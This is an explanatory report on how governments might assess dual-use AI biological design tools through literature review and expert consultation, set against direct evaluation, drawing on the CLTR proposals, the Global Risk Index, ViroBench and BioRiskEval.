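# Assessing dual-use AI tools from literature and expert consultation instead of model evaluation

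## What the method is and where it came from

Biologists and medical researchers use many specialised AI systems that predict how proteins fold, propose new molecules or simulate experiments. Some of these systems are dual-use, meaning that the same function can serve medicine or help someone cause harm. Literature-and-expert assessment is a way for a government to decide which systems deserve attention without running them and examining their output. The assessors read the published research on a tool, consult experts in the field, and judge what the tool can do and how someone might misuse it.

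The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, recommended the approach to the UK government in 2024. A year later CLTR and the research institute RAND Europe applied it worldwide in their Global Risk Index.

### Biological tools and general-purpose models

A biological tool is a specialised AI system trained on biological data, such as genetic sequences, to predict, design or simulate. The best-known example is AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind. A protein is a chain of small building blocks called amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold 2 takes the order of the amino acids, written as a string of letters, and predicts the protein's three-dimensional structure, with a reliability score for each part.

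One example of design comes from gene therapy, where doctors often carry a working gene into a patient's cells inside a vector, a virus stripped of its own genes so that little more than the protein shell remains. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, mentions a model that improves several properties of such shells at once, including how easily a laboratory can produce them and how well they withstand heat. Broadly, a tool of this type takes the sequence of a known shell, together with measurements on altered versions of it, and produces new sequences that should perform better, which someone still has to make and test. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI-generated designs often fail to work as intended, but the tools can still speed up research because testing their designs takes less time than devising new ones by hand.

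General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, perform many kinds of task and take instructions in plain language. Biological tools are much harder to use. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), many advanced ones require users to choose the right tool for the task, work from a command line, prepare the inputs correctly, write custom scripts and interpret technical output. The typical user is therefore a trained scientist with some programming skill.

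A handful of companies build the leading language models, but a fairly large number of research groups in many jurisdictions build biological tools, according to Halstead's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 such tools across 76 countries. Biological tools are also cheaper to develop. Halstead puts the hardware cost of training one very large protein model at around $1 million. Most cutting-edge tools are open, so anyone can download, modify and run them. A survey cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of 375 tools.

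The difference in interface is the least stable of these. Developers have begun to add chat interfaces to biological design software, and AI agents (general-purpose models that plan and carry out tasks with other software) can operate some specialised tools for a user. The Frontier Model Forum points to recent tests in which agents managed the initial steps of selecting and running several biological tools. Researchers have barely studied how much this helps novices in practice.

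Sandbrink (2023) distinguished language models, which mainly spread existing knowledge to more people, from design tools, which mainly extend what the most skilled people could do. Much of the debate still follows this distinction. Participants in a discussion summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) described the same two dynamics and thought they made any single approach to governance difficult.

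### Testing a tool and reading about it

A model evaluation is a direct test of what a model does. Smith, Rose and colleagues, in *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, describe two forms that matter for biological risk. An automated evaluation is a scored test, such as a set of questions with an answer key, that runs without a person interacting with the model. Testers can repeat it on later models. In red-teaming, people with different levels of expertise probe the model directly and try to get harmful output from it. Testers can combine the two by turning weaknesses found in red-teaming into items in a later automated test. Leading AI companies and the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) built much of their work on general-purpose models around these methods.

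In a literature-and-expert assessment, by contrast, all the evidence about performance is second-hand. It comes from journal articles, technical documentation, grey literature (reports published outside journals), and specialists' answers to questions. For the vector designer, the developers' paper reports which properties the model improves and whether the team made any of the designs in a laboratory. This helps establish the capability's maturity, meaning how far anyone has shown it to work, from a computed prediction up to laboratory confirmation. The code repository shows the tool's availability, meaning how easily an outsider can obtain and run it. A gene-therapy researcher can explain how much skill it takes to get comparable results. CLTR preferred this method for biological tools because tests would be hard to build for so many different systems and could themselves spread dangerous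 knowledge.

### Capability, misuse potential, uplift and risk

Discussions of dangerous AI tools often conflate four quantities. One is capability, which is what a tool can do regardless of who uses it or why.

Misuse potential depends on whether any of those capabilities would help with a step towards causing harm, and on whether a person with bad intentions could get hold of the tool. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the phrase to cover both dangerous capabilities and accessibility. An analysis of 57 leading tools, cited in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, found no correlation between misuse-relevant capabilities and accessibility, so an assessor needs to check each separately.

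Uplift is how much a tool increases an actor's chance of success over what that actor could do without it. The baseline matters because it is not zero. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that both novices and experts can cause biological harm without any AI. Uplift also depends on the actor as well as the tool, since a program that saves a well-funded laboratory a week of work may be useless to someone who cannot install it.

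Risk brings in how often people try and how bad the result would be. In its simplest form:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success,

added up over all the kinds of actor who might try. Uplift is a change in the middle term only. A tool may act on the other terms as well. Sandbrink suggests that language models could encourage more attempts merely by making success look easier, and the main worry about design tools concerns the last term, the harm that a success would do.

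The first and last of these quantities can differ widely. Suppose a university group releases a model that designs enzymes to break down plastic waste, with code that is free to download. Its capability is high, since nine in ten of its designs work in the laboratory, more than any rival achieves. It also has some misuse potential, because skill at designing proteins for a chosen job could in principle serve one stage of a harmful project.

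An actor's project might have just two stages, design and production. With older software, the actor has a 90% chance of managing the design but only a 2% chance of managing production, so the overall chance is 0.90 × 0.02, or 1.8%. The new model raises the design stage to 99% and the overall chance to 1.98%, an uplift of 0.18 percentage points. If actors of this kind make one attempt every ten years, the tool adds one expected success in roughly 5,500 years, and if the product cannot spread from person to person, the harm from that success is also limited. A mediocre tool that raised the production stage from 2% to 20% would give the same actor ninety times the uplift.

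Real assessors do not have such numbers. Smith and colleagues wrote that it was unclear which steps towards a biological weapon are the greatest bottleneck, and so which tools should cause most concern. Even when a capability is plainly worrying, people can disagree about its practical value. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* describes such a debate over an early AI model that predicted toxic chemicals. The doubts were that plenty of toxins are already well known and that the model did not address matters such as stability.

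Direct tests alone do not close this gap. One language model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, but that result measures capability rather than uplift. To measure uplift, researchers have to compare people who have the AI system with people who have, say, only the internet, and for legal and safety reasons they usually set harmless substitute tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports mixed results for general-purpose models: earlier studies, with small and possibly unrepresentative samples, found little or no effect, and a more recent one found substantial assistance.

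Estimating risk from uplift requires further assumptions. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* attempts this using historical cases, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable past events. In its main scenario, AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could complete a demanding piece of laboratory work by 10 percentage points, and a separate study of operational risk also gives significant results. The yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, an increase equivalent to about 10,000 expected deaths a year. These figures imply an average of about two million deaths per epidemic, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed severity as well as on the uplift. All the forecasts were highly uncertain.

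Anyone who claims that a tool raises risk should therefore provide a threat model, which is an account of who might cause harm, by what steps, and where the tool would help. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) calls for a threat model and a robust method of testing it, and found that the studies then available were often speculative or limited in method. A literature-and-expert assessment gives the most direct evidence on capability and availability. Its statements about uplift are estimates, because reading a paper does not show how much better an actor would do with the tool than without it.

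### The proposals of 2024

CLTR is an independent think tank based in Whitehall that works on extreme risks, as its adviser Sophie Rose told a UK Parliament committee. Its recommendation grew out of a report on AI and biological weapons that it published in October 2023. In the accompanying note, *Report launch*, Nelson and Rose explain that they sorted biological tools into subcategories by what the tools can do, how mature those capabilities are and which uses might carry a high risk of misuse. Their stated aim was to allow more precise risk assessments and to identify capabilities worth monitoring.

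In 2024, *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, a policy paper by Smith, Rose and colleagues, recommended that the government take on this work. It called for a structured review of the scientific literature, combined with expert engagement, that would cover the broad range of biological tools and be repeated regularly. The recommendation's heading assigns the task to the AI Safety Institute, but its text names the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the institute's parent ministry, as the lead. The paper also recommended researching technical safeguards and creating guidelines for responsible development, to which developers would at first commit voluntarily. CLTR did not think the government understood the risks, or how to reduce them, well enough to write regulation of the right scope. The assessment was meant to build that understanding and help decide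 which standards should apply to which tools.

John Halstead made a similar proposal in the same year on the research blog of GovAI, an institute that studies AI governance. Governments would first list potentially dangerous capabilities and estimate how much risk a tool with each one would create. They would then search published industry and academic literature for evidence that tools already released have those capabilities. He too wanted governments to repeat the exercise and cover the whole field, and he paired it with mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Worrying findings could lead to closer assessment, safeguards research, voluntary guidance or, eventually, a requirement that especially risky tools get government approval before publication.

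The proposals use different sources. Halstead relies on published literature alone. He argues that this makes the method safe, because an assessment that seeks no unpublished information should add little to what a malicious reader could already find. CLTR's version adds consultation with experts, who can make the assessment better informed by correcting a misleading paper or describing practical difficulties that nobody has written down. But experts may also voice a dangerous idea that is not yet in print, so Halstead's argument does not fully apply to CLTR's version.

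Halstead did see an information hazard (true information whose spread could enable harm) even in published facts. A government that gathers scattered findings into one document and marks the worrying ones has produced a guide to them, so he concluded that the results should not be shared publicly. Later practice is less strict. For the *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, a planned successor to the Global Risk Index, RAND plans to publish high-level summaries on a public website and keep the detailed assessments for trusted government audiences.

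The two proposals are not independent support for the method. Halstead credits CLTR's researchers with the point that literature reviews are safer and more feasible than tests, and three of the CLTR paper's four authors commented on his drafts. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a review of British AI regulation, also suggests that governments might do better to start with literature-based assessments than with limits on access to tools. It cites the CLTR paper for this and thanks Halstead in its acknowledgements. The idea has spread within a fairly small policy community, so the case for it has to rest on the arguments.

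Those arguments depend on particular features of biology. The field has many narrow tools, developers who publish their methods and results, outside specialists who can interpret them, and tests that are costly or hazardous. Whether the method suits other dual-use tools depends on how many of these features they share. Chemistry looks fairly similar to biology. Some chemical tools raise comparable concerns, law and treaty obligations hinder direct study, and evaluators have paid less attention to chemical risks than to biological ones. But chemical agents do not spread from person to person, as Sandbrink points out, so a level of concern calibrated on biology would need adjusting. In cybersecurity, the published record is less helpful because evidence of how attackers use AI comes mainly from incident reports and threat intelligence. The case for avoiding tests is weaker for general-purpose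 models because a few companies build the leading ones, most of them share a chat interface, and evaluators already test them before release.

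## The case against testing every tool

CLTR and Halstead argue that governments should not start by testing biological tools, though they do not rule out testing altogether. Together, they argue that a government cannot test everything, because the tools are too varied for one set of tests and testing costs more than reading. Nor can it easily limit itself to the riskiest tools, because it has no quick way to recognise them and does not know which steps towards a weapon matter most. Some tests would also produce the knowledge that testers hope to keep from spreading. On this view, a government should read widely first and use the results to decide whether to test anything. Smith and colleagues leave open whether tests will prove worthwhile at all.

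When they made this argument in 2024, they had little practical experience to draw on. A year later, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, still found no framework for evaluating large biological models comparable to those for language models, so they built one. The 2025 evaluation and a larger one from 2026 can be used to check parts of the argument, mainly the claims about variety and cost.

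### 1. One set of tests cannot cover all the tools

A test must give a tool an input and score its output. Chatbot inputs and outputs are nearly always text, but biological tools have no such common format. Smith and colleagues give the example of a test for whether a protein design tool could design new toxins, which would be useless for a genome assembly tool because it does not design proteins. The tools also require different skills to run, so a team that can operate one type may need outside help with another. In *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, a policy paper from an American consortium of engineering biologists, Rivera (2025) also expects the variety of inputs and outputs to make general test sets hard to build.

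But the field is less scattered than this suggests. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* describes a catalogue of 1,196 models released since September 2024, sorted into nine categories. Protein engineering and small-molecule design account for almost half of them. About a fifth of the models (253) are adaptations of an existing model, and 58 of those derive from a single family of protein language models. A few well-chosen test suites might therefore cover much of the field.

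*ViroBench* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the larger of the two recent evaluations, shows how much one test suite can cover. It tested 66 nucleotide models, which learn from DNA or RNA sequences much as a language model learns from text, using 58,314 viral sequences from public databases. In 12 of its 18 scenarios, the model classifies a virus by its place in the family tree or by the kind of host it infects. To check that the models were not just recognising close relatives of viruses they had already seen, the team set aside whole genera in some scenarios and the most recently discovered viruses in others. Performance dropped sharply in both cases. The other six scenarios measure how well a model predicts or continues a sequence.

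One benchmark could serve so many models because they all take the same few letters as input. But more than half of the models couldn't be tested on the six generation scenarios, which require a model that writes a sequence piece by piece. The 66 models are also less varied than they might seem, since they belong to 22 series, many of which come in several sizes or versions.

Wei and colleagues covered far fewer models. Their framework, BioRiskEval, has three parts, which measure how well a model handles viral sequences, predicts the effects of mutations and predicts virulence. They applied it to one genome model and used a protein model as a baseline in the mutation part. Running even these two models on the same test took extra work. The mutation data came as protein sequences, which the team had to convert into DNA sequences for the genome model, and each model needed its own scoring formula.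 The virulence part uses 369 records for one type of virus. The researchers acknowledge these limits and say they left several other capabilities of concern untested.

The premise is right about a universal test suite but too pessimistic about families of tools that share an input, where one team can build a test that runs on dozens of models. Neither evaluation comes close to covering all of protein design tools, small-molecule generators and programs that simulate experiments.

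### 2. The riskiest tools are hard to pick out in advance

If a government cannot test every tool, it might test only those most likely to be dangerous. For language models, two shortcuts for choosing which to test are who the developer is and how much computation went into training. Training computation, or compute, is the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs while the model learns, and it predicts a language model's capability fairly well.

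Smith and colleagues object that some of the best biological tools need little computing power. AlphaFold 2, which transformed its field, used about 3 × 10²¹ operations. That is about a thirtieth of the 10²³ operations that the 2023 US executive order on AI set as the reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order's threshold for other models was a thousand times higher. Developers of models above the threshold had to tell the government about their plans and risk management, including any efforts to find dangerous capabilities. Halstead found only three publicly known models that appeared to exceed the biological threshold in 2024. He also noted that no biological tool reached the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, which ended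 the US reporting threshold.

A low count would not matter if the models above the line were the ones to worry about. Rivera shows why they may not be. AlphaFold 3, a newer structure predictor, took 1.38 × 10²³ operations and so falls just above the threshold. A well-known model that designs entirely new proteins took 2.14 × 10²⁰, more than 600 times less. Rivera thinks that designing new proteins could create greater hazards than predicting the structure of a given one, yet only the predictor would have had to report. (AlphaFold 3 is not among Halstead's three, so even a list of the models above a fixed line may depend on who draws it up.)

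Lowering the threshold would not help much. Epoch AI has compute estimates for only a small subset of its catalogue, because the models' designs vary so much that compute is hard to work out, and those estimates range from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴. It also thinks that the amount and quality of data limit biological models more than compute does. Consistent with this, Ye and colleagues found that the diversity of a model's training data mattered more than its size. In a public ranking of 72 models that predict the effects of mutations, which Rivera cites, a model with a handful of parameters came tenth, ahead of some much larger ones.

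The other shortcut, the identity of the developer, is more useful than CLTR judged it to be. Universities produce the vast majority of the models in Epoch AI's catalogue, but companies and the United States are far more prominent among the 72 models it classes as notable. An institute with limited staff could start with those 72.

A model counts as notable if its paper has more than 100 citations or appeared in *Nature* or *Science*, if more than 1,000 users have bookmarked its code, or if a prominent group built it. Apart from the developer's reputation, these are signs of attention, and most of them build up only after release, when an open tool is already on other people's computers. A dangerous model from an unknown group would therefore not qualify in time. The largest category among the 72 also includes the leading chatbots, which their developers already test.

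The remaining option is capability itself, which Rivera would use instead of compute to trigger closer review. But someone has to test a tool or read about it to learn what it can do before applying that criterion. The premise is therefore a good argument for reading as a first filter, but it gives no reason to avoid testing the tools that the filter selects.

### 3. Nobody knows which step is the bottleneck

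A government could also concentrate on tools that help with the hardest step of making a weapon, if it knew which step that was. Smith and colleagues point out that different tools help at different stages. Protein design tools might help someone devise a more dangerous agent, while simulation tools might reduce the number of experiments needed. Which tools matter most also probably depends on who is using them. A poorly funded group may gain most from tools that make a known pathogen cheaper to produce, and a well-funded group from tools that help design something new. Two years later, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still found no clear and consistently applied boundaries around the capabilities that create the greatest risk.

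The same uncertainty makes test results hard to interpret. Researchers often score a predictive model by rank correlation, which measures how closely the model's ordering of candidates matches the order found in experiments. A score of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. If a new version of a model improves from 0.4 to 0.5, an attacker is closer to success only if choosing between candidates was what held the project back. Rivera concludes that such scores are difficult to turn into a risk assessment and wants tests that measure what a person can achieve with the tool.

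The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) runs an international working group on evaluation practice with the Chinese organisation Concordia AI. In its outline for the group, NTI (2026) says that an evaluation may examine a bare model, a complete system, a set of safeguards or the effect of AI access on human performance. It says that each type supports different conclusions and that none measures biological risk directly.

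These objections apply as much to reading the literature as to testing, though. A journal article about a protein design tool does not show where a weapons project would get stuck. In *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, Aharony (2026) raises the possibility that laboratory skill and access to equipment remain the main barriers. If so, even excellent design models may add little to the risk of a catastrophe, and both testing and reading would matter less.

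CLTR answers that reading takes fewer resources than testing, so assessors can cover every kind of tool without first deciding which step matters, and that the work itself should improve their understanding of the threat. The first point is convincing. The second depends on whom the assessors talk to, because knowledge about bottlenecks comes mostly from people who have done the laboratory work or studied past weapons programmes, and much less from papers about software. CLTR's version includes such people. Halstead's list of capabilities, each with its estimated risk, requires somebody to have already worked out which step matters.

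Reading about a tool has a practical advantage over testing it while it remains unclear which step of the threat model to measure. An assessor's notes can cover everything the tool's developers reported, so a government can return to them and reorder its priorities when the threat model changes. A test measures only the step it was built for, and if that turns out to be the wrong one, the testers have to build another test.

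### 4. Testing can create dangerous knowledge

Halstead contrasts biological tools with chatbots. People who red-team a chatbot mostly want to know whether a non-expert could get information from it that experts already have. With a biological tool, they may need to know whether it can produce something new, such as the design for a virus that has never existed. If it can, the testers then have the design. To find out whether it works, they might have to make and study the virus, which would be difficult and very dangerous.

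Smith and colleagues describe a second route that does not depend on the tool's success. If a test includes a task from weapons development, its writers must describe that task in some detail, and anyone who obtains the test materials gets those details. Many developers of biological tools share this concern and, in a statement Halstead quotes, ask evaluators to take care "to avoid creating roadmaps for misuse".

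Some protein designers think such fears exaggerate how useful a design is. According to Rivera, several of them argued at a workshop in January 2025 that a computer's output becomes a hazard only when somebody makes the molecule, and that finding one that works takes extensive laboratory screening. Rivera accepts this for current tools because their predictions are so imperfect. Aharony cites an experiment in which researchers used a genome model to design viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 285 designs they synthesised, 16 worked, or about 6%. At that rate, a single untested design probably won't work, but a list of several hundred would include some that do. Rivera, however, expects the tools to improve so that fewer candidates need screening, and prefers to catch threats at the design stage.

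Many tests produce no designs, which is a more serious difficulty for the premise. Wei and colleagues compared a model's predictions with measurements that other scientists had already published. They point out that all their data and code for running the models were already public, and conclude that the study does not add to the threat. Most of ViroBench similarly tests models against answers known in advance. Halstead's worry applies much less to these retrospective tests than to open-ended attempts to get something new out of a tool.

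But retrospective tests don't answer his question, because a model that reproduces known results may or may not be able to go beyond them. In ViroBench's generation scenarios, the statistical likelihood that a model assigned to sequences was a poor guide to whether its output respected basic biological constraints. A good computational score is therefore weak evidence that a sequence would function. Laboratory work could show whether it does, but would bring back the danger that retrospective tests avoid.

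Aharony suggests working with harmless biological substitutes as far as possible and restricting the publication of some results. The bacterial viruses, for example, provide laboratory evidence about a model's design ability without putting people at risk of infection. How far this evidence applies to a more dangerous task depends on how similar the two tasks are, which is a matter for expert judgement.

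Tests that use public data can still produce harmful results. A malicious reader can use a table that ranks models by their skill at a worrying task to choose which one to download. A literature review can be misused in the same way, which is why Halstead wanted governments to keep theirs confidential. Reviewing the literature is clearly safer only when the alternative is a test that generates new designs, spells out a dangerous procedure or requires someone to make a hazardous product.

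### 5. Testing costs more

According to Smith and colleagues, building evaluations across the range of biological tools would take considerable resources and technical skill, while risk assessments take fewer resources. Halstead calls the likely costs of red-teaming unreasonable. Neither gives a figure, so the premise that testing takes too many resources rests on expert judgement. There appears to be no published budget, headcount or tally of working hours for either method. The papers on BioRiskEval and ViroBench do not report what the work cost, and RAND names members of the team behind its planned Risk Index Observatory but gives no budget.

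The evidence on staffing is indirect. Thirteen people at five organisations wrote the BioRiskEval paper, which focuses on one model, and nine wrote the ViroBench paper, but author lists don't show how long anyone worked. Aharony comes closest to a staffing estimate, though a very loose one. A single experiment might show that the supposed gap in safety research on biological models does not exist, a few researchers might fill it in a year, or it might need a new subfield. Aharony writes that few people have the necessary skills, and that those who do are either still training at universities or earning large salaries in industry.

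Software can now do much of the reading. Epoch AI's searches produced roughly 34,000 candidate papers, which language models screened for basic facts about each tool. People checked every report of safeguards but fully annotated only the 72 notable entries. RAND plans a similar approach, with a language model doing the preliminary screening and experts reviewing the tools that matter most. Finding and describing tools this way takes little human effort, but judging how someone could misuse them still requires specialists, and automation saves less of their time.

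Assessing tools from the literature has not yet been shown to cover more systems than testing them does. The Global Risk Index covered 57 tools, while ViroBench tested 66 models. The Index, however, included many kinds of tool and considered availability as well as capability, whereas ViroBench tested one kind of model on tasks from one area of biology. Outside such projects, testing is rare. Only 2.3% of the models in Epoch AI's catalogue come with any report of a risk-related evaluation before release, and 68% of those are leading language models. That leaves about nine specialised biological systems out of nearly 1,200. Possible reasons are cost and the lack of incentive for academic groups to run such tests, since hardly anyone requires them.

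The number of tools also affects which method takes less work, because most of the work on an automated test comes before the first result. In an invented example, a team needs 200 working days to build a test for one family of models and one day to run it on each model, while a literature-and-expert assessment takes five days per tool. For ten tools, testing takes 210 days and the assessments take 50. At 50 tools both methods take 250 days, and beyond that testing takes less time. CLTR's premise is therefore most plausible for small, unusual groups of tools and least plausible for large families of similar ones. Red-teaming and laboratory experiments save less time in this way, because people have to repeat much of the work for every tool.

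A lower price is also little reason to choose a method that fails to answer the question. Aharony observes that a catalogue can record a model's size, its openness and its developer's safeguards without showing what the model enables. Without better measurements, governments might base decisions on those proxies. This criticism is fair for a catalogue but applies less to an assessment that examines laboratory results and asks specialists to interpret them. Such an assessment still depends on what the developers chose to measure. The criticism does not undermine Smith and colleagues' conditional claim that the extra expense and danger of a test are unlikely to be justified where literature and experts provide enough information for a decision.

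### General-purpose models and the limits of the argument

Most of these premises don't hold for large language models, which share a chat interface, so a tester can put the same questions to all of them. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes several question sets that work this way. One covers practical virology problems and is so hard that expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. Others ask about laboratory protocols, genetic sequences and the interpretation of figures. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* presents the biosecurity organisation's benchmark, which checks whether models refuse dangerous biological requests while still answering legitimate ones.

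Evaluators know which models to test because there are so few leading developers and compute is a reasonable guide to capability. The tests are also less hazardous, because most of them concern knowledge that experts already have. Model developers can also act on the findings, which NTI says they use to decide whether to strengthen safeguards, restrict access, increase monitoring or change their release plans. A university group that has already put its tool online for anyone to download has fewer of these options.

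Only the uncertainty about bottlenecks carries over fully, since a high score on virology questions still does not measure uplift. When general-purpose agents operate biological tools, testing the agents and tools separately may also miss what they can do together. The Frontier Model Forum considers some developers of leading models well placed to test the combination.

The argument against testing every tool therefore holds for a group of tools that meets the following conditions. The tools have no common input and output, so each new test serves only a few of them. They have many developers, and no easily observed feature identifies the dangerous ones. A test that answered the important question would have to generate something hazardous. Finally, publications and specialists can supply enough information for the decision.

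Nucleotide models no longer meet the first condition, and public data now allow at least some useful tests of them that create no new hazard. A government assessing them today has good reason to use such results alongside the literature, while remaining wary of open-ended red-teaming. For an unusual tool from a small laboratory, reading is still the only practical place to start. The argument also doesn't cover models that pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies build for their own use. Much of that work is never published, so Epoch AI has little insight into these models and an assessor has little to read. A tester would need the company's permission.

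## How an assessment is carried out, step by step

The main practical example of an assessment based on literature and expert consultation is the Global Risk Index, which Webster and colleagues produced for CLTR and RAND Europe in 2025. According to RAND Europe webinar slides (Zakaria, 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*), the team wanted an up-to-date picture of the most advanced biological tools and a procedure that others could repeat to judge the risk of each one. The results should help a government decide which tools to examine further, for example through computational tests.

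The procedure has six steps. The team defined categories of tool, searched for tools that fit them, drew up a shortlist, described the field as a whole, assessed each tool on the final list and combined each tool's ratings into one score. The search found 1,131 tools, and 57 of them reached the detailed assessment. Of these, 13 were rated Red and 15 Amber, and the other 29 need no immediate action. Every step involves judgement, even those that look clerical, and the early choices limit what the later steps can find.

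### Step 1: Define the categories

The Index divides biological tools into eight categories. *Biosecurity Statements Repository* (Shiying. H and ptnhean, 2025) adapts seven of them, and categories from an earlier CLTR report, for a collection of developers' public statements about biosecurity. The table below follows its examples, except for the genomes row, which is a general description.

| Category | What a user typically provides | What the tool returns |
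|---|---|---|
| Protein engineering | A three-dimensional protein structure | Amino acid sequences that should fold into it |
| Small biomolecule design | A target molecule and a desired property | The structure of a molecule, such as a possible drug |
| Viral vector design | The part of a vector's protein shell to alter | New amino acid sequences for that part |
| Genetic modification and genome design | A DNA sequence and a goal | Proposed edits or a new sequence |
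| Pathogen property prediction | Genome sequences | A score or class, such as the risk that an animal virus will pass to humans |
| Host–pathogen interaction prediction | Protein sequences from a host and a virus | Likely interactions between them |
| Immune system modelling and vaccine design | Sequences of an immune receptor and a protein fragment | A prediction of whether the receptor will recognise the fragment |
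| Experimental design, simulation and automation | A workflow, its variables and laboratory equipment | Better settings, simulated results or real ones |

Searchers use the categories as a checklist, and assessors use them to compare a tool with others that do similar work. Without the categories, searchers could easily overlook less familiar types of tool among the many programs for designing proteins and small molecules.

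Drawing the boundaries takes judgement because the categories overlap. Some describe what a tool produces and others what people use it for. A program that redesigns the shell of a gene-therapy vector produces protein sequences, so an assessor could file it under viral vector design or protein engineering. Shiying. H and ptnhean associate AlphaFold 3 with three categories. Zakaria warns that the boundaries between biological tools, large general models of biology and general-purpose AI are blurring, and that fixed categories miss risks that arise when capabilities combine in new ways.

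The way tools are categorized can change the totals considerably. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues, 2026), produced at a three-day hackathon in April 2026, used data from Epoch AI in place of the Index's own list of protein engineering tools. The dataset contained 361 models but left out several influential protein models because Epoch AI had classified them as general-purpose. Another influential tool was missing from Epoch AI's data entirely. Errors like these distort comparisons between categories more than they distort the rating of any single tool, as long as the search includes that tool under some category.

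### Step 2: Search for tools

According to Zakaria, the team found 890 of the 1,131 tools by searching the scientific literature, another 196 through expert suggestions, and the last 45 through a targeted search. This breakdown should be treated as provisional because it appears on a slide marked as not cleared for public release and no other document confirms it, but the total also appears on slides without that mark.

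At this stage the searchers only need to establish that a tool exists and fits a category. An abstract, a code repository or a specialist's recommendation may be enough.

If the breakdown is right, it helps compare the two 2024 proposals. The three figures add up exactly to the number of unique tools, so the team apparently counted each tool once, under one source. It may have credited the experts only with tools that the literature search had missed. If so, a search of publications alone, as Halstead proposed, would have overlooked about one tool in six. Many of those tools probably have published papers, and a broader search might have found them. But it is hard to choose search terms for a tool that nobody on the team has heard of, and specialists can help with this.

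The searchers also have to decide whether to include software that has no paper, and whether a new version of a program counts as a new tool. Epoch AI's catalogue reached a similar total from recent releases alone, and it includes adaptations of existing models, so the two projects evidently counted different things. Neither total covers the whole field, and the difference between them doesn't measure how fast the field is growing.

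### Step 3: Draw up a shortlist

At five working days per tool (the invented figure from the earlier comparison), a detailed assessment of all 1,131 tools the search found would take one person 5,655 working days, or about 26 years. Assessing 57 tools would take the same person 285 working days.

The team therefore narrowed the list twice. It first selected 367 tools with potential frontier capabilities, meaning they might be among the most advanced of their kind. From these it chose 57, which Zakaria calls a "minimal set", balancing the tasks within each category, the types of tool and model design, and the misuse-relevant capabilities. The figure of 367 and the criteria for variety appear only on the uncleared slide, though RAND separately describes the 57 as state-of-the-art tools.

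Choosing a varied set of tools is a sensible way to save work. If a dozen programs do the same job in much the same way, a government can learn a good deal about the others by studying one closely, and the assessors can spend their remaining time on different kinds of tool.

To pick tools with different misuse-relevant capabilities, the team has to judge roughly what those capabilities are before it has done the reading. At this point an assessor would probably rely on abstracts, developers' claims to have beaten earlier tools, and reputation among specialists. All of these favour tools whose developers advertise them well. A powerful tool described in a paper that makes modest claims could miss the shortlist, and that mistake would be harder to notice than a wrong rating, since nobody would look at the tool again until the next assessment.

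### Step 4: Describe the landscape

In the fourth step, the team looked at the field as a whole, recording when developers released each tool and where they were based. This requires much less reading than judging how a tool could be misused. Zakaria reports rapid growth in all eight categories. Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research, partly because a search for the most advanced tools favours recent ones.

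Zakaria reports that the 1,131 tools have developers in 76 countries and the 57 have developers in 24. Manlangit and colleagues rank the United States first among the contributing countries and the United Kingdom third. The 57 tools average 2.4 per country. If the leading countries account for much of the total, most of the others must have one or two tools each, unless the team counted international projects once for every country involved.

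Assessors may have to decide which country to assign a tool to, since research teams often span several. Manlangit and colleagues used the institution of the corresponding author, the person who answers questions about a paper, and assigned 103 of their 361 models to a country by hand. Shiying. H and ptnhean also record the location of the developers' host institution, not their nationality. A different rule would assign some tools to different countries, but it would hardly change the practical conclusion that no government has authority over all the developers.

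Zakaria also says the team recorded "risk chain mapping" and "potential for change", though the slides do not define either term. Risk chain mapping presumably means matching types of tool to the stages of a threat model. Potential for change may refer to how quickly the tools in a category could become more worrying. Both would require much more judgement than recording dates and locations, and an error in the threat model would affect the team's assessment of every tool in the category.

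### Step 5: Assess each tool

The assessors rated each of the 57 tools for misuse-relevant capability, maturity and availability. Zakaria does not give the levels of these scales. They may be in the Index's full publication, which *BioTIER* (2026) cites as *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools: Summary Assessment & Methods Report*. The scales in the next table are invented and only illustrate the kind of distinction such ratings require.

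| Rating | Misuse-relevant capability | Maturity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little connection with any step towards harm | The developers report computed results only | Only the developers and selected partners can use the tool |
| 2 | Would help with such a step, but no more than existing tools do | The developers have confirmed some results in a laboratory | Outsiders can use it after registering or applying |
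| 3 | Would help with such a step more than existing tools do | Other laboratories have repeated the results | Anyone can download a working copy |

Suppose a university group releases a program that predicts whether a patient's immune cells will recognise a fragment of a tumour protein. The assessor reads the group's paper and learns that the developers compared the program's predictions with measurements others had published, but did no experiments of their own. The assessor therefore gives the program a 1 for maturity. The code is public, but users have to ask the group for the trained parameters (the numbers a model learns from its data), so the program gets a 2 for availability.

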